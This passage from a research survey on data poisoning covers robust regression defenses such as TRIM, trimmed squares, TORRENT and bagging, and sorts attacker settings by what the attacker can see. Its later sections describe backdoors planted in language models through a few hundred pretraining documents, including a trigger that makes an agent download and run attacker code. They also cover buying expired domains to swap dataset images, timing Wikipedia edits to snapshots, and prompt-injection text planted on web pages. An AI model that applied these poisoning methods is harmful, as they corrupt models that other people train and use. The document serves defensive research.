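A *partition* defense assigns each record to one of many separate groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the record, trains a model on each group, and predicts by a vote among the models. Adding or removing one record affects only one model. If 800 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 200 for another, an adversary has to change at least 300 votes to produce a tie, so 299 added records can't change the outcome. This holds even if the adversary has seen all the data and knows the rule. But if 1% of a million records are bad, those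 10,000 records are enough to put ten in every group.

*Bagging* trains each model on a random subset of the records, and the subsets may overlap. If 100 of a million records are bad, a random subset of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, so most models train only on clean data. With 700 bad records, only about half of the subsets are clean, and with 10,000, almost none are.

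For regression, the analyst can take the median of the models' predictions instead of taking a vote. In both defenses, training on smaller subsets tolerates more bad records but produces less accurate models.

### Is it worth hiding the data?

Canonne and colleagues see secrecy as a potential partial defense against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that "private data does not afford much more robustness than public data". The results are mathematically consistent because Blanc and Valiant treat any polynomial increase in sample size as small, and the gap that Canonne and colleagues found is polynomial.

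Which reading is more useful depends on the cost of data and on the algorithm. In the mean-testing example, secrecy would save 95 million observations, which matters a great deal if each one is a medical scan, but only an analyst with unlimited computing time would get that saving. The saving appears to be zero for fast tests and is at most a constant factor for statistical query algorithms. The evidence favors Blanc and Valiant's reading for algorithms that people can run in practice and that already withstand oblivious corruption.

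Secrecy can help more when an algorithm is fragile and the analyst can't collect a larger sample. For example, hiding the sample would have protected the Lasso method that failed only against adversaries who had seen the data. This protection would have required no extra observations, but it would have lasted only as long as the data stayed hidden.

Subsampling also depends on a secret, but a much smaller one, because the adversary may know every record and the whole algorithm as long as it doesn't know which records the analyst will draw. If the analyst uses a predictable random seed, the adversary can work out the subset and concentrate its corruption there. With a million records and a subset of 1,000, an adversary who can change just 0.1% of the data could then replace the entire subset. The analyst should therefore draw the subset with fresh randomness after the data are final.

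## How well do trimmed-loss defenses resist optimized poisoning of linear regression?

Defenses that fit only the points with the smallest residuals can almost completely stop attacks designed against ordinary regression, but they can fail when the planted points lie close to the genuine data. The evidence is mainly experimental. Security researchers usually search for a damaging attack on real data and then check whether a defense stops it. Theorems about contamination models, by contrast, bound the damage from every possible attack.

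### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. Their attacker adds points to the training data until they make up a fraction ε of the total. The planted points P may have any covariates and responses within the range of the genuine data. The attacker chooses P to

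maximize the average of (y − x·b̂)² over clean data,

where b̂ is the vector b that minimizes the sum of (y − x·b)² over the clean points and P together.

The problem has two levels because each choice of poisoning points P changes the solution to the learner's minimization. Suppose the clean data are six points on the line y = 2x, with x from 1 to 6, and the learner fits a line through the origin by least squares. The attacker may add two points with x between 0 and 10 and y between 0 and 20. The most damaging choice is to put both at x = 10 and y = 0, which lowers the fitted slope from 2 to 0.63.

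With hundreds of covariates, the most damaging attack is usually too hard to compute exactly. Jagielski and colleagues instead adjust the planted points step by step until the damage stops growing. This finds a locally optimal attack, which may not be the most damaging one overall.

The study tested the attack on three datasets, used to predict patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and sale prices of houses. After coding, the datasets have 167, 89 and 275 covariates, respectively. The tests covered least squares and three variants that penalize large coefficients (ridge regression, the Lasso and the elastic net), with 4% to 20% of the training data poisoned.

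In the worst case, the attack multiplied the mean squared error by 156. With 20% poisoning and the Lasso, the predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At 8% poisoning, the figure for half the patients was still 75%. The attacks did relatively less damage on the loan data, which a linear model fits poorly even without poisoning.

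### Real or substitute training data

Jagielski and colleagues compared an attacker who knows the training set with one who must design the planted points using only a substitute dataset. The second attacker is sample-oblivious, but the corruption isn't design-oblivious because the attacker, like the forger with a slope of 7, still pairs each planted response with chosen covariates.

The table gives the squared error after the substitute-data attack, divided by the squared error after the attack with the real training set.

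| Dataset | Lasso | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| House prices | 1.78 | 0.48 |

In five of the six cases, the attack was no less effective when the attacker didn't know the sample. Not knowing the sample can't help, because an attacker who knows it could ignore it. The ratios above 1 probably reflect random variation and a search that misses the best attack, so the measured errors understate the possible damage. Jagielski and colleagues leave the exception, ridge regression on house prices, for future work.

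Another, much faster attack uses only summary statistics of the data and queries to the fitted model. Switching to substitute data changed the damage it caused by at most about 11%.

Hiding the training data therefore gave ordinary regression little protection. The small example suggests why, since an attacker could choose the point x = 10, y = 0 knowing only the allowed range and the upward trend.

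### Fit, trim and refit

Several older robust methods did badly against the optimized attack. On the house data, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60. Huber regression increased the error to 3.3 times that of the undefended model. The Huber loss limits the influence of a large residual but not of an extreme covariate. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and rejects those that leave too many outliers, reduced the error, but only to 4.7 times its original level.

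Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defense called TRIM:

1. Pick (1 − ε)n of the n points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all n points under this fit.
3. Keep the (1 − ε)n points with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept points stops falling.

In the small example, two of the eight points are poisoned, so TRIM keeps six. If it starts with the clean points from x = 2 to x = 6 and one planted point, the first fit has a slope of 0.95. If it starts instead with the clean points from x = 1 to x = 4 and both planted points, the slope is 0.26. The table shows the size of every residual under each fit.

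| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual for slope 0.95 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Residual for slope 0.26 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

From the first start, the planted points have the two largest residuals. TRIM drops them, refits and gets the true slope of 2 after one round. From the second start, the clean points at x = 5 and x = 6 have the largest residuals. TRIM keeps the six points it started with, so it stops at a slope of 0.26. Of the 28 possible starting subsets, 11 lead to the true slope and 17 to a wrong one.

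TRIM always stops, because neither of its two steps can increase the error on the kept points and there are only finitely many subsets to keep. One step keeps the (1 − ε)n points with the smallest residuals, which minimizes the error for the current line, and the other refits the line to minimize the error on those points. But TRIM can stop at a subset and a line that are each the best for the other, even though another pair has a much lower error. In the example, the squared errors of the six kept points add up to about 104 at the slope of 0.26 and to zero at the true slope.

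An analyst can run TRIM from many starting subsets and choose the result with the lowest error on the kept points. This is easy with eight points, but a random subset of a large dataset almost always contains poisoned points.

In the original experiments, TRIM performed far better than this example suggests. For ridge regression and the Lasso, its error was at most 1% higher than the unpoisoned model's, and it usually took at most a few dozen rounds. However, TRIM was given the correct number of poisoned points, and the attacks targeted ordinary regression and were not designed to evade TRIM.

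### Guarantees against every attack

The idea behind TRIM goes back to Legendre, who suggested in 1805 that analysts reject equations with unacceptably large errors and solve again using the rest. Rousseeuw (1984) introduced *least trimmed squares*, which jointly chooses β and which (1 − ε)n points to keep, to minimize the sum of squared residuals over those points. TRIM searches for this minimum but may stop at a local one. Finding the true minimum is hard even for linear regression, as *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) points out.

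Least trimmed squares offers protection because it keeps poisoned points only if their residuals are small. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) uses this argument to show that an adversary "can do nothing" against a related trimmed estimator if the clean data have no noise and the poisoned points are a minority.

For noisy data, Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound on the exact minimum that makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the planted points. The clean points are one possible choice of (1 − ε)n points, so the exact minimum has a total error no larger than that of the ordinary fit to clean data. At most εn of the kept points are poisoned, so at least (1 − 2ε)n are clean. The mean squared error on those clean points is therefore at most

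(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

times the mean squared error of the ordinary fit on all the clean data. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the factor is 1.33.

This bound doesn't cover the clean points that the estimator dropped, which at ε = 0.2 could be a quarter of the clean data. In the earlier example of a drug that few patients took, an attacker could add a larger group of fake patients who took the drug and responded differently. Least trimmed squares might then fit the fake patients and drop the real ones who took the drug, and the bound would still hold.

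TORRENT, a 2015 algorithm by Bhatia and colleagues, uses almost the same loop as TRIM, but its first fit uses all the data. Its guarantee against adaptive corruption of the responses applies to the loop rather than to an exact minimum that may be unattainable.

The proof compares two quantities. Λ is the largest sum of squared covariates, in any direction, over any εn rows. It limits how much the corrupted rows can pull on the fit. λ is the smallest such sum over any (1 − ε)n rows, and it measures how firmly the kept rows hold the fit in place. Without noise, TORRENT finds β exactly if

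(1 + √2)·Λ < λ.

By direct calculation, this condition holds for ε up to about 5.4% when the covariates are Gaussian and the sample is very large. The theorem's limit of 1/65 (about 1.5%) is therefore stricter than the condition requires in this case. An attacker who can plant extreme covariates can easily make the condition fail, because a few such rows make Λ very large.

With ordinary noise, TORRENT's error bound is of order σ for small enough ε and doesn't shrink with more data. This bound is loose, since an adversary who corrupts 1% of the responses can force an error of only about 0.016σ on the best estimator. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) proves a sharper bound, roughly proportional to ε, for a similar iterative method under strong contamination when the covariates have sub-Gaussian tails.

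| Method | Adversary, after seeing the data | Proven result |
|---|---|---|
| Least trimmed squares, Gaussian covariates, no noise | replaces whole rows | exact recovery for ε below 1/2 |
| Least trimmed squares, any data | adds whole rows | bounded error on (1 − 2ε)n of the clean points |
| TORRENT, Gaussian covariates, no noise | changes responses | exact recovery for ε below 1/65 |
| TORRENT, Gaussian covariates, noise | changes responses | error of order σ for small ε |
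| TRIM, any data | adds whole rows | stops after finitely many rounds |

The experiments on TORRENT don't test its guarantee against adaptive adversaries. Bhatia and colleagues corrupted randomly chosen responses with random errors, so the corruption was oblivious to the covariates. In sparse regression, TORRENT recovered β even with 70% of the responses corrupted, which would be impossible if an adversary had matched the errors to the covariates.

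A guarantee can also be useless if real data don't meet its assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues tested a sparse regression method whose theorem requires uncorrelated covariates with light tails. On their datasets, the method's error was as much as 63,087 times that of the undefended model.

### Guessing how many points are poisoned

In practice, the analyst doesn't know ε and has to guess it. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, studied how TRIM performs when that guess is wrong. A guess that is too low leaves poisoned points in the data, while one that is too high makes TRIM discard genuine points, and the error on new data rises again.

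The proposed remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses of how much of the data is poisoned and measures the error on the points it keeps. This error drops sharply as the last poisoned points are removed and then changes little, so iTrim stops at the first guess after which the error barely improves.

Müller and colleagues tested the defense against an attacker who has only substitute data and doesn't know the type of model. They used 26 datasets and seven models, three of them nonlinear. Adding 4% of poisoned data roughly doubled the squared error of most models. In the warfarin test, they added only 2%, about the average share of the data supplied by each of the 59 contributors. The table shows the mean absolute error in the predicted dose.

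| Model | Clean data | 2% poisoned | 2% poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

Without a defense, the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth for most models. With iTrim, the median fall across the seven models was zero.

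Huber regression needed almost no defense against the 2020 attack, although it had failed against the optimized attack in 2018. The 2020 attack takes covariates from real records and changes only the responses, so it creates large residuals but no unusual covariates. A defense's success against one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another. iTrim also relies on a sharp drop in the error, which an attacker could prevent by adding points with small residuals.

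*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stronger attack and another defense. The attack counts errors on earlier planted points as part of the damage. At 20% poisoning, it produced a larger squared error than the 2018 attack in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four models. On a bike-sharing dataset, its errors were about 0.15 to 0.16, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the 2018 attack.

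The Proda defense fits a model to each of many small random groups of points, so that at least one group is almost certain to contain no poisoned points. For each model, it keeps the (1 − ε)n points closest to the fit and refits on them. It then chooses the model with the smallest error on its kept points, rather than combining the models as bagging does.

Proda avoids TRIM's dependence on a single starting subset, but each of its groups must contain more points than there are covariates. With five covariates and 20% poisoning, 38 groups of six points are enough. With all 275 covariates of the house data, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²⁷ groups. Wen and colleagues tested the defense with only three to eight covariates per dataset.

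Wen and colleagues recommend assuming a high poisoning rate, which seems to contradict Müller and colleagues' finding that high guesses do harm. This is probably because Wen and colleagues measured error on the points that the defense kept. Discarding more points almost automatically lowers that error, even if predictions for new data get worse. Both groups agree that guessing too low is harmful. On the house data with 20% poisoning, Proda's error was 0.075 when it assumed a rate of 10% and 0.005 when it assumed the correct rate.

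### Planted points that resemble clean data

The 2018 and 2020 attacks maximize damage within the allowed range, so their planted points often have large residuals. An analyst who notices these points may discard the whole dataset. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the attacker a second objective, to keep the planted points close to what a model trained on clean data would predict. This attacker knows the training data but not which defense the analyst uses.

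Experiments on loan, heart disease, housing and energy use data tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which removes points with an unusual effect on the gradient of the loss. When the attacker gave most weight to stealth, most defenses produced a larger error than no defense at all. Some also did worse than no defense when the attacker cared only about damage and the poisoned fraction exceeded about 15%.

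These comparisons use an undefended model as the baseline. The stealthiest attacks do less damage to that model, so a defense can perform worse than no defense mainly because it discards useful clean points. That matters to an analyst deciding whether to use the defense, but it doesn't mean that stealthy attacks are the most harmful.

TRIM can fail even when it is given the correct number of poisoned points. In a synthetic example, it began to miss some of them at about 24% poisoning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that this many poisoned points shift the fitted line toward themselves until the clean points have residuals at least as large as theirs. TRIM gets stuck in the eight-point example for the same reason.

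BayesClean, a defense proposed in the same paper, doesn't need a guess at ε. It fits a Bayesian regression, which attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, and rejects points that lie too many standard deviations from their predicted values. Poisoned data that conflict with the clean data increase the estimated standard deviation, so the cutoff adjusts to the data. BayesClean did better than most other defenses when more than about 20% to 30% of the data were poisoned, and was competitive at low rates. But it has no guarantee against all attacks, and the tests didn't include an attack designed against it.

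Trimming shows a similar weakness outside regression. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies it to language models tuned on people's choices between pairs of answers, where an attacker reverses some of the choices. Against an attack that reversed the most influential choices, trimming reduced the distance to the cleanly trained parameters from 25.2 to 8.25. Against a targeted attack, it increased the distance from 30.7 to 32.3, while a version of trimming with an added penalty reduced it to 21.2.

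Better attack searches could make such tests more informative. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) rewrites the two-level problem for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, in a form suited to global optimization. If a solver finds the true maximum, it gives the worst possible damage for that dataset, model and set of allowed changes, whereas a step-by-step search gives only a lower bound on that damage.

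## Which real poisoning settings are effectively oblivious?

Many real attackers are sample-oblivious, or close to it, but almost none are design-oblivious. Someone who plants bad data usually chooses which input each bad output goes with, and the theorems about corrupt majorities don't cover that case. Accidental corruption is closer to design-oblivious, especially when it comes from sensor faults unrelated to the input.

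Three questions place a setting:

- Did the attacker act before anyone drew the sample?
- Could the attacker see the other data?
- Could the attacker choose inputs and outputs together, or at least see an input before choosing its output?

An attacker who acts before the sample is drawn and can't see the other data is sample-oblivious. An attacker who can choose outputs based on the inputs is not design-oblivious, even if they know very little about the sample. The answers below for workers, raters, insiders and accidents are based on these definitions, not on field studies.

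| Setting | Acts before the draw? | Sees the other data? | Fits outputs to inputs? | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages published before a crawl | yes | much of the web, but not the selection | yes, writes both | sample-oblivious, can only add |
| Pages changed after a dataset's index is public | no | nearly all of it | yes, picks images to go with captions | adaptive, on a limited set of rows |
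| Edits timed to an encyclopedia snapshot | yes, by minutes or hours | the rest of the encyclopedia | yes, writes both | nearly adaptive, can also delete |
| Crowd workers who label items | no | only their own items | yes, sees each item | covariate-dependent responses, if assignment is random |
| Users who rate model outputs | usually | rarely | yes, writes the prompt and picks the rating | sample-oblivious, can only add |
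| Insiders with the full dataset | no | yes | yes | strong contamination |
| Sensor faults unrelated to the input | not deliberate | no | no | design-oblivious, if the error is additive |
| Data-entry errors | not deliberate | no | often, by accident | usually not design-oblivious |

### Web pages published before a crawl

Developers *pretrain* a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of which crawlers collect from the web. The input is the text so far and the output is what comes next, so whoever writes a web page writes both. Someone who posts a question about which of two airplane makers is better, followed by an answer, pairs an input with an output, just as the forger paired each x with a response near 7x.

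Design-oblivious poisoning of the web would mean inserting wrong words at random places in other people's text without reading it, which would probably be a poor attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite earlier findings that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, but that tiny amounts of adversarial noise can cause targeted mistakes. The contrast resembles the one in regression, although for neural networks it has been observed rather than proved.

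It is harder to say whether an attacker who publishes web pages is sample-oblivious, because the web is public and the attacker can read most of the pages that a crawler will visit. A sample-oblivious attacker may know the distribution but must not know the sample drawn from it, which here is the set of pages that the crawler collects and the developer's filters keep.

That selection is severe. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages without knowing which pages a crawler will visit. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated three probabilities:

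| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for quality and language | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues added their comments to stored copies of pages, not the live web, to avoid harming real sites. Their estimate therefore doesn't include the effect of spam protection, which would lower it. It also uses the filters of only one open dataset, Dolma 3.

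This attacker can be partly adaptive in two ways. Common Crawl regularly publishes new snapshots, so an attacker can read one before planting pages for the next, and a developer may train on both. This resembles malicious noise because the attacker sees only the earlier data. Developers of open datasets also publish their filters, so an attacker can test a draft page against them. However, the attacker still can't remove anyone else's page.

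People already plant text for machines to read well before a crawl collects it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) starts from 9,676 Common Crawl pages that contained hidden or planted instructions for AI systems in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65% already had such instructions. Those instructions are meant for models that read the page while doing a task, not models in training. According to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), a project called Poison Fountain does target training, by asking site owners to feed crawlers computer code with deliberate errors. Nobody has published a measurement of its effect.

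### How many documents does a backdoor need?

A *backdoor* is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

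They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

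The attack is sample-oblivious because anyone could write these documents without seeing the rest of the training data. Canonne and colleagues suggest keeping the data secret as a partial defense, but that would not have prevented this attack.

However, the experimenters put the documents straight into the training set, so the study doesn't show that an outsider could get them there. It also doesn't show that the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output to German.

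In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. Their attacker can add documents making up at most 0.1% of the pretraining text but knows nothing about the clean data, the model or the later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker.

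How the documents presented the trigger mattered a great deal. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. The table shows how often the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all the clean training.

| Trigger | Sample conversations | Ordinary prose |
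|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 0% | 10.5% |

At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many documents gave 0.8%, so it shows little more than a nonzero effect.

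Graf and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning persisted less. They planted short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison raised the preference for the favored company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the preference was 54.0% in the poisoned model and 51.3% in a clean one. The surviving effect was generally smaller in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors were stronger in larger models. The format of the poison may explain part of the difference, since the effect of Hu and colleagues' sample conversations also mostly failed to survive. The target may also matter, since a preference between two companies is different from a response to a trigger. Neither study separates the two explanations.

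At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an outsider would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to succeed with 250, which is feasible with automated posting. Placing 2,500 poisoned pages would take about 1.9 million attempts, and placing 500,000 would take about 385 million. The attacker would probably need more attempts than this, because the comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

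### A backdoor is not an average error

Poison backdoored the largest model of Souly and colleagues even though the corrupted fraction was only ε = 0.0000016. In linear regression under Huber contamination, the unavoidable error at that ε is about 2.5 millionths of σ. This theory is consistent with the backdoor because it bounds an error in β for covariates like those in the clean data, where the trigger never occurs.

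An extra covariate shows how this works. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise:

y = x·β + γt + noise.

In the clean data t is always 0, so those rows contain no information about γ. Suppose an attacker plants 250 rows with ordinary covariates, t = 1 and responses 1,000 too high. Least squares then estimates γ at about 1,000, whether there are a million clean rows or a billion, and predictions for inputs without the trigger hardly change. The Huber loss gives the same estimate, and so does TRIM in practice, since the planted rows have small residuals once γ is 1,000. This is like the drug that only one patient took, except that here the attacker supplies every row with information about the coefficient.

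Design-obliviousness matters for backdoors because a backdoor is by definition a link between an input and an error. If the 250 errors landed on rows chosen without regard to t, almost all of them would fall on clean rows, and γ would stay undetermined.

The example is consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, but it doesn't explain how language models learn. One planted row is enough to corrupt a least-squares fit, while 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to succeed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Language models also have billions of parameters and a non-convex loss, and there is no true β to recover.

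Tests of average quality can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The closest thing to average error in this literature is in Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in *perplexity* on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The increase roughly followed a power law,

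Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

where the exponent a wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

A smooth theory predicts a = 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to ε². The regression floor scales the same way, since its error is of order σε and its squared error is therefore of order σ²ε².

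To get other exponents, Halder and colleagues analyze a ridge regression in which rare, very large covariates carry much of the information. The analyst caps the influence of each observation. A high cap keeps the rare informative rows but gives the poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on ε. If the probability of a covariate scale above u falls like u^(−q), the extra error is of order

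ε^(q/(q+2)) when the number of covariates grows in proportion to the sample, and

ε^(2−2/q) when data are far more plentiful than covariates.

With q = 4, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 reduces the extra error by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The poison in this model follows Huber contamination, and its errors all have the same sign as the covariates, so they don't cancel. Halder and colleagues present the connection to language models as a hypothesis. They used larger poison fractions than the backdoor studies, so their curve gives little information about how 250 documents affect average quality.

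### Public indexes and predictable snapshots

An attacker who knows exactly what a dataset contains may be able to replace some of its contents, rather than publish poisoned data and hope it gets collected. Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed. Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone could buy such domains and serve different images to later users, an attack they call *split-view poisoning*. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

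This attacker acts after the index is fixed, and can read every caption and download most of the other images before choosing what to do. It is almost fully adaptive, but it can't change the captions and can only control rows whose domains are for sale. Since a lapsed domain would otherwise return nothing, the attack resembles Blanc and Valiant's adaptive adversary that can only fill in blanks.

To measure the effect, Carlini and colleagues trained an image-and-text model on a local copy of LAION-400M that they had altered. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 purchasable images whose captions contained the label and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. The model assigned the chosen label to that picture for six of the ten labels. Each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made a safety filter reject nine of ten harmless pictures. The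 attacker selects rows by their captions and supplies an image to match, so the corruption depends on both.

The team bought six domains for each dataset and recorded more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. But a search of two datasets for signs of earlier attacks found none.

A dataset's maintainers can block the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. An attacker, like any other web author, must then post the image before the maintainers compile the index. The check also rejects images that site owners have only resized or re-encoded. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original version.

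Datasets use Wikipedia's official snapshots, so a false edit can survive in the training data even if an editor soon reverts it. The snapshot process takes articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reverted edits last more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English articles. Across other languages, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits, and they expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

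An attacker who edits Wikipedia just before the snapshot can read nearly all the text it will contain, and can delete true statements as well as add false ones. This attacker is almost fully adaptive if the dataset is made only from Wikipedia, but sees only a small part of the sample if the dataset is a large pretraining set. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues.

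Carlini and colleagues estimate that taking the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed edit. This lowers the corrupted fraction but doesn't make the corruption design-oblivious, because the attacker can still fit false text to its surroundings.

None of these pretraining studies compares two attackers who have the same budget when only one can see the data. They therefore show that a public index makes access easy and certain, but they don't measure how much an attacker gains from reading the other rows. For ordinary regression, the substitute-data attacks suggested that this gain is small.

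### Workers, raters and insiders

A crowd worker doesn't choose the items but sees each one before labeling it, so a dishonest worker can choose each wrong label based on the item. If the platform assigns items at random and dishonest workers receive a fraction ε of them, they can corrupt at most about that fraction of the labels for any type of item. This is the model of covariate-dependent responses, in which consistent estimation is still possible for small ε, but convergence is very slow.

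The protection from random assignment disappears if workers can pick their own items. Suppose 10,000 medical images include 300 of a rare disease, and dishonest workers supply 5% of the labels. Under random assignment, they label about 15 of the 300. If they can choose, their 500 labels are enough to cover all 300, and the dataset may then contain no correct information about the disease. Assigning each item to several workers would help in both cases, as long as the dishonest workers don't end up with the same items.

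A careless worker who clicks at random is less harmful, but the resulting corruption still isn't design-oblivious. It is independent replacement, as with the sensor that returns zero.

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have more freedom than assigned workers, because they also write the prompts. A group of users can concentrate on one subject, or include a trigger in their prompts and rate bad answers highly. They normally can't see or delete other people's ratings, so the corruption is sample-oblivious and additive. But if the developer retrains on new ratings every month, users can try the updated model and learn something about the earlier data.

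Souly and colleagues tested poisoning at this later stage. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, and added examples in which it complied after a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that there is less research on how feasible this is than on the feasibility of web poisoning.

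An insider who can read and edit the whole dataset is the strong contamination adversary. Carlini and colleagues exclude insiders from their analysis by assuming that everyone who maintains or downloads a dataset is honest. An insider who can read the data but not edit it might still publish web pages that a later crawl collects, and so add data adaptively without being able to delete any. An insider who controls the training code can see any random subset that the analyst draws, so subsampling offers no protection against them.

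### Sensor faults and typing errors

An accidental error can still depend on the covariates. The missing decimal point from the first regression example multiplies a response by ten, so the error is nine times the response. Since the response contains x·β, the error does too, even though the typist never looked at x. With a true slope of 2 and no noise, the error is 18 at x = 1 and 90 at x = 5. If a random 10% of rows lose their decimal point, the least-squares slope tends to 3.8. If 60% do, the median of the slopes becomes 20.

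Other common mistakes fail to fit the oblivious model in similar ways. If someone pastes part of the response column one row too low, each of those responses sits next to another row's covariates, which in an unsorted file is independent replacement. A sensor with a maximum reading of 10 is wrong only when the true response is above 10, which happens more often at some covariate values than at others. The majority theorems don't cover typing errors in covariates, because they assume that the covariates are correct.

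The faults that qualify as oblivious add an error to the reading at times and in amounts unrelated to the inputs. Interference on a cable is one example, and a loose connection that occasionally shifts the reading is another. If the shift is always upward and affects most readings, it changes the estimated intercept, but the other coefficients can still be accurate.

Even interference can line up with the covariates by coincidence. Suppose a laboratory tests a material at low temperatures in the morning and high ones in the afternoon, and a machine next door disturbs the readings every afternoon. The errors then rise and fall with temperature. An experimenter who sets the temperatures can prevent this by running the tests in random order, which makes the timing of the interference independent of temperature. Someone who only collects existing records can't do this, and would need another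 reason to believe that the interference is unrelated to the covariates.
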